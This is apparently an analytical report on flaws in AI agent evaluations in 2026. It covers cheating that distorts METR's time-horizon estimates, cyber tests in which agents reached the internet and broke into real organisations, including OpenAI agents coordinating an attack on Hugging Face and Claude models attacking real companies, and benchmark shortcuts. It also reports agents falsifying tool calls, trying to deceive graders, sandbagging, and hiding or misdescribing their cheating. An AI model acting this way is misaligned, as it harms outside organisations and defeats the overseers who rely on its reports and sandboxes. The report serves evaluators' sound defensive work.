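The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, but that range isn't a safe compromise because neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about which rule to use.

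**Counting cheating as failure** treats the model as unable to solve the task honestly in that run. This is reasonable if the model cheated after running out of ideas, but too harsh if cheating was just quicker. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the solutions to some bugs, but could apparently fix most of those bugs without doing so.

The 11.3-hour estimate could also be too high, because the standard rule still counts a run as a success if METR's checks missed the cheating in it. Even METR's best monitor missed some of the reward hacking in the MALT transcripts. Human reviewers and several detection methods should do better than one monitor, but METR doesn't know how many cases they missed.

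The standard rule has the advantage that METR can apply it to every model. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a model that often takes shortcuts on tasks it could have solved will lose more from the rule than an equally skilled model that rarely does.

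**Counting cheating as success** assumes either that the model would have solved the task anyway or that finding an exploit is as good as doing the task. METR's tasks are meant to measure software and research skills, and reading the expected answer from hidden code doesn't show that a model has them. The estimate is also about 17 times METR's 16-hour limit for reliable estimates. As with the 64 hours in the invented example, there are no tasks of that length to check it against.

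**Discarding cheating runs** can bias the estimate, even though the evaluator doesn't have to label them as successes or failures. As with any faulty runs, discarding them leaves the estimate unbiased only if the model would have passed them honestly about as often as it passed the remaining runs on equally hard tasks.

Discarding the cheating runs can make the estimated horizon too high or too low, depending on why the agent cheated. In the invented example, the agent passed 5 of the 11 honest runs on 16-hour tasks, or 45%. If it would have passed 4 of the 9 cheating runs honestly, the 14-hour estimate from discarding them is about right. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck and would have passed only one of the nine, the horizon would be about 9 hours. If it cheated to save time and would have passed eight, the horizon would be about 38 hours.

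Discarding runs can also remove whole tasks. If METR flags all six runs on a task, it has no data left on how well the model can do that task. This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on several informative long tasks. The missing tasks aren't random, because they are the ones on which the model cheated in every run. With so little evidence left from long tasks, it is hard to rule out even a very long horizon, and the upper limit of the interval rises into the thousands of hours.

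METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that came from OpenAI rather than from METR's runs. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

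### What the logs can't settle

Logs can establish that a model cheated. For example, a reader can examine the submitted code and see that it reveals the hidden tests. But the reader still doesn't know what the model would have submitted if the exploit hadn't worked.

The order of events can hint at whether an agent would have solved the task honestly. If it tries several honest approaches for hundreds of steps and reads the hidden answer only after they fail, it probably would have failed the task. The hint is much weaker if the agent finds the answer in its first few steps, because it never had to do the rest of the task itself. Honest runs on the same task can also help, but with six runs per task there may be only one or two, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's long tasks had none.

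Closing the loopholes and running the model again would be a better way to find out. METR thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might also reduce the number of disputed runs. But both changes alter the test, so a fair comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models would require METR to run those models on the revised tasks too, if they were still available.

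The choice of rule can also affect the trend in time horizons, though the trend has been more stable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the horizons’ doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

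This makes sense because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But cheating can affect some models much more than others. If the rule makes little difference for older models but changes a new one's horizon by a factor of 24, it can also change the slope. So the stability ErnestScribbler found doesn't show that disputes over cheating would leave the trend unchanged.

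*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff considered none of the results useful.

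Longer tasks can provide evidence in the range where the old suite had almost none, but the three rules will still give different results if models keep finding ways to cheat on those tasks. Having people score a task removes one of the ways GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which was to extract the automatic tests. Evaluators then have to check whether the scorers agree with one another.

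## Tests that reached real systems: the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into the computers of real organisations. In such tests, an agent is supposed to be able to reach only the machines the evaluators have built for it. This isolation is a safety measure, but the score also depends on it. With internet access, an agent can look up the solution, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on SWE-bench Pro. If it can contact other agents, it may submit their work, and the runs are no longer independent. If it attacks the wrong machine, it isn't attempting the task. A test with simulated targets therefore didn't work as intended if its agents acted on a real company, whatever they scored.

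### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a given software vulnerability and retrieve a flag. In July, OpenAI ran the benchmark on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company switched off the filters its products use to block cyberattacks, in order to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had its own container without direct internet access and could install software from an internal package server.

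All the agents shared that server, so they could leave notes for one another, and flaws in its software let them reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They started with login credentials that users had exposed on the web, broke into the company's production systems, and copied private data and code.

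OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. The first note asking other agents for help dates from 12 May, during a training run. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using such notes and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

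On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July (UTC), agents were on the internet again.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and about five and a half hours later responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They connected the runs to the break-in on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

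OpenAI took about nine days from the first theft of data, early on 11 July, to realise that its agents were probably responsible. The July alarms came from security monitoring and from the victim. The agents had discussed the attack openly in their transcripts, but OpenAI's report doesn't mention anyone reading those before the alert on 19 July.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI's account is roughly that the agents wanted the answers. It writes that they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the grader worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive for the attack.

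Their best evidence is the order of events. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. If they had only wanted answers, they could have stopped there. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any run that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to deceive or alter this supposed grader. The agents searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might have shown how the grader decided. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, so an answer key would have been of little use.

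One of the main coordinating agents also pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's servers helped host the test's targets, which would have let agents replace their targets with easier ones. It seemed to drop this idea when the other agents found no such connection.

OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the transcript check. The grader accepted any correct flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. CVE-Bench had the same fault, because its grader also checked only the result.

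The inference about motive is fairly firm when it describes what the agents wrote and worked on before the attack, but weaker when it explains why each of the 700 took part. Hundreds joined after others had found a way in, and Wijk and colleagues say a general inclination to help other agents also played a part. The researchers had no access to the internal model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so they couldn't test whether it would have left Hugging Face alone if it had known that nobody would check its transcript.

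The three investigators also had to rely on a model to do most of the reading, because they spent only six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the logs. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript. One analysis overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators checked what they could by hand and expect other errors remain.

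### What the OpenAI record lacked

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They couldn't use this set to work out what share of agents joined the attack, because it left out many that didn't. For their third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Among 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

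The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Container resets had deleted parts of many transcripts, and others ended early. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, also contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. An analyst who suspects such tampering can compare the transcript with records the agent can't reach, such as network logs kept on a separate machine.

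Almost everything the investigators read came from 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June and of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's open connection

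OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April.

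All six were capture-the-flag runs that used an environment from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. In the prompt, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online. According to Anthropic, the models used a connection that was already open, although Fortune (2026) reported that they "broke out" of the test environment.

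In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It attacked the real company instead and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

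In this case, the transcripts did reveal the problem. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. Once someone searched the logs for internet access, finding all three incidents took two days. The earliest evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months or more because nobody had looked for it.

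Anthropic doesn't describe how it searched or how many cases the search could have missed, so three incidents is a minimum. The company says the tests lacked a prior check of every route to the internet, live monitoring of the logs, and a thorough enough review of transcripts or network records. Anthropic was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account, so the descriptions of Claude's reasoning were the company's own.

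### Two further cases and the delay before disclosure

Google and the UK's AISI have each acknowledged a case as well. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it made between 25 and 28 July. Google confirmed in September that an incident had occurred in a test Irregular ran in May.

| Tests | When they ran | Reported extent | When the case became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | from 7 July | about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
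| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | earliest incident in April | 6 runs, 3 organisations | 30 July |
| AISI's cyber tests | 25–28 July | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | by 26 August |
| Google's case, in a test run by Irregular | May | one test | September |

Google's case took three to five months to become public, and Anthropic's earliest took about as long. AISI's took a month at most, since Wijk and colleagues link to AISI's incident report in their own. The people running a test may have known about the incident much sooner.

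The table can't be used to rank how often agents misbehave. AISI's 10 runs are 8% of its total, while Anthropic's 6 are about one in 23,500, but AISI counted "unsanctioned actions", a broader category than the break-ins to real organisations that Anthropic counted. Anthropic's total also covers many kinds of tests over a long period. Irregular was involved in two of the cases, which suggests that one vendor's set-up can affect several developers but doesn't prove that the two cases had the same cause.

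### Configuration faults and the agents' conduct

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure of the model to act as its developers intend). That is a fair explanation of how Claude got online. It also partly explains the attacks, because the task was to break into a machine, the prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and such tests often contain realistic details.

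In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. The false assurance about the internet doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued, because the internal research model had received the same assurance and stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

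A sealed network would have prevented the harm in all three incidents, but it wouldn't have changed how these models reason about a target that might be real. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but this is weak evidence that newer models behave better, because each model faced a different scenario. Anthropic also warns against reading much into three cases.

A false belief excuses some of Claude's conduct, but not that of OpenAI's agents. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended vulnerability, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Still, the design of the test made such behaviour more likely. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark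 but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Some of that difference may come from hard tasks rather than impossible ones, because agents spend longer on hard tasks and participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed. Training also contributed. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings when the expected tools were missing, and that this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

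Impossible tasks are faults in the test, and evaluators should remove them. But an agent that attacks outsiders when it gets stuck could do the same in real use, where some requests will also be impossible. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, its production prompt and scaffold cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, so their conduct depends heavily on the set-up. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

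### What happened to the scores

Neither company says what it did with the capability results from the affected runs. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July but doesn't say in its report whether it discarded the earlier scores, corrected them or repeated the runs. Anthropic doesn't mention scores in its account.

The incident may have had only a limited effect on any overall pass rate OpenAI calculated. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board. If there were 20,000 runs and the rest were sound, those 1,200 could shift the pass rate by at most 6 percentage points. Results for individual tasks could be much less accurate, because the affected runs were concentrated on a few tasks. Other agents may have reached the internet without using the board.

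Some indirect evidence suggests that few agents submitted the flags they had generated. OpenAI says that no model has ever produced a correct answer to any of the 198 unsolved tasks, although its grader would have accepted a generated flag. If that count includes the July runs, either the agents didn't submit those flags or OpenAI excluded them. Many agents probably never submitted anything, since a large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. The investigators didn't look closely at what the remaining agents submitted.

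Anthropic's six runs are too few to noticeably change an average over thousands. The open internet connection is a bigger problem for its scores, because many other runs may also have had it, and in those Claude could have looked up a solution without attacking anyone. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs had internet access or whether Claude used it to look up solutions.

### Reading logs while the agents are running

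All of this transcript review happened after the harm, but live review could have prevented some of that harm. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in its reasoning during the attack, and a live scanner for such statements could have stopped the run.

OpenAI is now extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool calls to training and evaluation runs, and aims to cover every model that has tools. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI made the claim after using its knowledge of the incident to improve its searches, and it gives no false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, which METR considered manageable for its own reviews, 20,000 runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI's monitors page staff around the clock only for the most severe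 alerts.

An alert also has to lead to action. On 27 June, responders found the message board and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new procedure, the system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

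An agent can still do a lot in an hour. Mythos 5's package was online for only about that long before the registry's security system removed it, so an alert triggered by its publication could have come too late. Earlier in the run, Claude considered whether publishing would be wrong, and an alert at that point might have come in time. For actions that can't be undone, having another model review a tool call before it runs is safer. OpenAI already offers customers such a system, and in OpenAI's preliminary tests on Hugging Face transcripts, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

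Anthropic has promised to expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts, improve its tools for investigating them and check its vendors more rigorously. It gives no target for response times.

Evaluators need to test the isolation itself, even if they monitor runs live. Before each batch of runs, a script inside the container can try to reach an outside address, and the evaluators can hold back the agents if the script succeeds. This would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection before the first run. It wouldn't have been enough at OpenAI, where the direct route was closed and the agents had to find a flaw to get out. Evaluators there would also have had to attack their own package server, or give each run a separate one.

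## What clean logs leave undecided

If a test has a fault that no agent has used yet, the logs may contain no sign of it. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such faults in AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 long research and engineering tasks. An agent could use shortcuts to get credit on 24 of the tasks, although agents had solved several of those 24 properly.

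### The shortcuts in AutoLab

The AutoLab audit was part of a larger study of 2,385 runs, most of them by Claude Opus 4.8, from 15 benchmarks. Shao and colleagues had one run for each AutoLab task. They examined the task's instructions, the files that build the agent's environment, the submitted work, the grading code and, where available, the agent's actions. They checked whether the test offered a shortcut, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. A score is misleading only if the grader gave credit that the agent hadn't earned, so an agent that opens a hidden answer file but ignores its contents still gets a valid score.

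The audit sorted the tasks by where the shortcut came from:

| Source of the shortcut | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | A speed test repeats the same input, so a program can store the answer |
| Hidden state | 8 | The agent's environment contains the answers to the final test |
| Public answer | 4 | The best possible solution is already published |
| Predictable test data | 1 | The fixed shape of the data reveals how to solve the task |
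| No shortcut found | 12 | |

The first two rows make up 19 of the 24 tasks. One of these tasks, *smallest_game_player*, requires the agent to train the smallest neural network that predicts positions in a simple board game accurately enough. The agent can read the folder that contains the test positions and their correct labels. It could get the maximum score by submitting a function that looks up the labels, paired with a network that has no parameters. The audit found no evidence that the agent did this.

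In *radix_sort*, the agent has to write a program that sorts 50 million numbers quickly. The harness times five runs on the same numbers, so a program could save its first result and return it in the other four. The agent wrote a real sorting program instead. In *hash_join*, a database task, the expected results were in a folder the agent could read, and the agent again did the work itself.

The agent did benefit from a shortcut in *discover_sorting*, where the goal is to find the shortest possible sorting procedure of a certain kind for 16 inputs. The task description mentions a publicly known solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution without any recorded search and got full marks.

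The paper's detailed results support only the claim that a shortcut existed in 66.7% of AutoLab tasks. The abstract describes this figure as "exposures and reward hacking", which readers could easily take to mean that agents cheated on that many tasks. Shao and colleagues found the shortcuts by reading files and didn't try them out, so some may not work in practice.

### Why a clean log can't clear a test

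A single log can prove that a fault affected a run, for example if it shows that the agent's program returned the stored labels and the grader gave it full marks. But a hundred runs without such a program don't prove that the agent can't access the labels. Clean logs can support the narrower claim that the agent didn't use the shortcut in those runs. On *hash_join*, for example, the agent's score may be valid even though the task is flawed.

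Some invented numbers show how slowly clean runs build confidence in a test. Suppose two-thirds of a benchmark's tasks have a shortcut, as the audit found for AutoLab, and that agents use a shortcut in either 10% or 1% of their runs when there is one. An evaluator picks a task and reads several independent runs without finding any use of a shortcut. The chance that the task has a shortcut anyway is:

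| Clean runs read | If agents use shortcuts in 10% of runs | If agents use them in 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 64% | 66% |
| 10 | 41% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 55% |

With *p* as the initial chance of a shortcut, *q* as the share of runs that use it and *n* as the number of clean runs, the calculation is:

chance of a shortcut = *p*(1 − *q*)^*n* / (*p*(1 − *q*)^*n* + 1 − *p*)

Fifty clean runs are strong evidence that an evaluation has no shortcut if agents often use shortcuts when they can, but very weak evidence if agents rarely do. The next model may also behave differently from the one in the logs, so a team that repairs nothing because Claude Opus 4.8 ignored the labels is relying on every later model to ignore them too.

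The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the evaluator recognises every use of a shortcut. Shao and colleagues compared their model judge with human labels on 53 runs of Frontier Science, a test of scientific research tasks. In 38 of the runs, the agent had copied the solution from the paper behind the question, and the judge caught 29 of these. The judge found no problem in 22 runs, but the agent had copied the solution in 9 of them (41%). That share is so high partly because copying was so common in this sample.

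Some shortcuts are hard for even a careful reader to recognise. The larger study found no problem in 139 runs of MLS-Bench Lite, in which agents improve machine-learning methods. But Shao and colleagues also built adversarial probes on MLS-Bench tasks that had otherwise looked clean, and found three kinds of shortcut. One appeared in a task where the agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The agent tried about 200,000 starting values for the random-number generator until it found the one the test used. It could then work out the best option every time, which raised its score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0.

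In another probe, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The test listed causes before their effects, and a program that relied on this order scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. The program opened no forbidden file, and assumptions about order are common in this field. A reader would have to know how the test generates its data to see what was wrong.

A search can also leave out some logs. Anthropic has since reported that its review of runs with internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. When the company scanned them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. CAISI's counts of cheating are lower bounds for a similar reason.

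### Testing the task and the grader directly

Evaluators can look for a shortcut without waiting for an agent to find it. Four simple checks would cover many of the faults described so far:

1. Run a reference solution in the agent's environment. If it fails, the task may be impossible or the grader may be wrong.
2. Submit an empty answer and several plausible wrong ones. None should get full marks.
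3. Log in with the agent's permissions and try to open the grader's files, the test data and the reference solution.
4. Write a program that cheats in an obvious way, such as by storing its first answer, and see whether it gets credit.

The second check would have exposed a fault in WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to summarise a book chapter, but it read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness marked the empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score. The fault was visible in the log only because an agent happened to submit nothing.

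Shao and colleagues recommend fixes based on the same checks. The harness should create the hidden test data only after the agent has finished, in an environment the agent can't reach. Speed tests should use new, secret input for each timed trial and clear anything the program has stored.

Direct checks have a similar weakness to logs, because a check that finds nothing rules out only the routes somebody tried. They also miss faults that depend on how a run goes. A reference solution for a τ-bench task would pass even if the simulated customer sometimes confuses the direction of a flight, because that mistake appears only in some conversations. The two methods are useful together because they tend to miss different faults.

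### Would better design make log review unnecessary?

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that evaluators should simply build better tests. Most of the problems that log analysis has revealed are benchmark mistakes, such as wrong answer keys and leaked solutions. If the designers had avoided these mistakes, log readers would have had nothing to find.

AutoLab supports much of this objection. Most of its shortcuts come from two design mistakes: keeping the grader's files where the agent can read them, and timing a program repeatedly on the same input. An agent doesn't need to be especially inventive to exploit either mistake, and a designer with a checklist could have avoided both. Better design also protects every later evaluation, while a log review covers only the runs that somebody reads. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore fix known faults before paying for a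 model to read thousands of transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the premise is correct in theory, but that even the most rigorous designers can't foresee every shortcut. They expect shortcuts to become harder to foresee as tasks get longer and their success conditions less clear.

There is good evidence for the reply. Almost a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were faulty, although its developers had tried to exploit them before release. Safeguards can also create new ways to exploit a task. Shao and colleagues describe cases that the developers of another benchmark, EdgeBench, found while building it. In one, code that supplied the answer ended up in a part of the program that the anti-cheating check didn't inspect. In another, the agent made more than 400 submissions and used the error reported for each submission to reconstruct the hidden targets. This feedback was a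 normal part of the task, and a designer might reasonably have considered it harmless.

The reply shows that evaluators need to watch what agents do in a test, but not that reading logs will reveal every unforeseen route. A scanner with a list of known tricks can miss a new one, and a human reader may mistake it for good work, as the MLS-Bench probes suggest. Kirgis and colleagues themselves call log analysis necessary but not sufficient.

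The objection is also little help with results that already exist. A company choosing a model today can't redesign the tests behind last year's scores, but it may be able to ask for the logs. Designers also often learn from logs what to repair. It makes sense to test the task first, then run some agents, read their logs, repair the faults and test again.

### What models wrote about their own cheating

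The study of cheating that AISI published on 21 July 2026 suggests that reviewers would miss a lot if they relied on an agent's reasoning when reading logs. The reasoning can show what the agent was trying to do, and it is often the easiest part of a log to follow.

AISI tested five models on capture-the-flag tasks with explicit rules, and no prompt told the models to cheat. A language model then read the reasoning and actions in each run and marked any attempt to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, there were 475 runs per model. The Decoder gives the rates from AISI's charts, from which the approximate number of runs follows:

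| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

Models often tried to cheat by searching the web for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks training methods matter more. The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough that they could be due to chance. The rates cover attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. They are also minimums, because the scanner may have missed some cases. AISI tested the scanner on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it missed, but the post doesn't include that estimate.

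Models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it reasons before each step, wrote no reasoning before the cheating action in 87% of its cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of its cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have access to their full reasoning.

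These gaps can distort comparisons between models as well as counts. Suppose the percentages apply to runs. A reviewer who looks only at reasoning could find cheating in at most 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 1.2% of Opus 4.7's, and might conclude that Sol cheats more than six times as often. In the full logs, the rates are 12.6% and 9.1%, so Sol tried to cheat about 1.4 times as often. Most of the apparent difference would come from how much the two models write.

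A scanner that searches for reasoning about cheating would also raise false alarms, because some models considered a forbidden action and decided against it. Other models took the forbidden action after considering it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol questioned whether a certain way of controlling the servers would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action.

Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either. They didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts, and they called them wrong less than half the time. Even when a model acknowledged an action that AISI counted as cheating, it often described the action as permitted. AISI thinks some of this may be genuine misunderstanding. Whether a model misunderstood the rules or concealed what it did, its answer gives a reviewer a poor substitute for the record of its actions.

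Reviewers should therefore start with the commands, web requests, file changes and final submission, and use the reasoning to help interpret them. If an agent opened an answer file, its reasoning may show whether it understood what the file was. To find out whether the agent used the answer, reviewers have to compare the file with the submission.

A model can recall a solution from training without looking anything up, so the only clue may be in its reasoning rather than its actions, as with GPT-5.2's memory of Django. Three of the 53 Frontier Science runs also relied on memorised answers without using tools, and these fell outside the audit's scope.

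Records kept outside the agent's environment provide another check. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. In a separate incident on 28 July, AISI first noticed a problem when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor.

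### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out it is being tested. This matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave. If a model refuses harmful requests mainly when it recognises a test, its refusal rate will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. A test of hacking skill is less affected, as long as the model still tries its best.

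AgentHarm accidentally gave models a clue that they were being evaluated, through the file path containing the word "benchmark" that Dubois and colleagues mention. *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, the website for Transluce's transcript tool Docent, reports that the agent in AgentHarm transcripts frequently suggests it is in an evaluation. Reviewers who found such remarks could read the preceding messages and trace some of the remarks to the file path.

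A model's remark that it is in a test is evidence because models are more likely to write this when something in the environment suggests it, and because the remark, once in the transcript, can influence later steps. It doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed, and some remarks are only guesses.

The absence of a remark is much weaker evidence, because a model can pick up on a clue without writing about it. In another invented example, a model recognises the test in half of its runs. It says so in 30% of those runs, and it wrongly guesses that it is in a test in 1% of the others. A remark in a transcript then raises the chance that the model recognised the test from 50% to 97%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 41%. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, which is a good reason to expect many unwritten thoughts about tests as well.

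The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that beliefs about a test can affect behaviour in several ways:

- **Refusing.** Claude stopped refusing in Transluce's AgentHarm rerun, but the path that Transluce had shortened also contained the word "harmful", so the change may have had nothing to do with recognising a test.
- **Underperforming.** Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that very good answers to physics questions would be penalised, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and its score was the same as if the thought had never occurred to it.
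- **Looking for the answers.** Harness Guide's *Eval Awareness*, an anonymous online guide, describes a model that recognised a public benchmark and went after its answers on 2 of 1,266 questions. This is a second-hand account, and the rate is only 0.16%.
- **Taking more risks.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a real registry after convincing itself that it was in a simulation.

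Recognition can therefore make a model look better or worse than it would in ordinary use. These individual cases don't show how often recognition changes what a model does. They are also easy to overinterpret, because someone who searches thousands of transcripts for a suspicious sentence will probably find one. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an AISI report criticised many tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers' wishes) because they relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

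Evaluators could learn more from a controlled comparison, in which they run the same model on the same tasks with and without the clue and compare its behavior. For AgentHarm, they would need to change the word "benchmark" separately from the word "harmful". To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 30% to 20%, they would need about 290 independent runs with the clue and another 290 without it. The comparison should include all the runs, even those in which the model doesn't mention a test, because the clue may have affected those too.

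A model may still recognise the test after evaluators remove one clue, because the task itself may look artificial or the model may remember it from training. But evaluators can find some clues before the first run by reading everything the agent might see, including error messages. If AgentHarm's developers had called each tool with a deliberate mistake and read the error message, they would probably have noticed the path.
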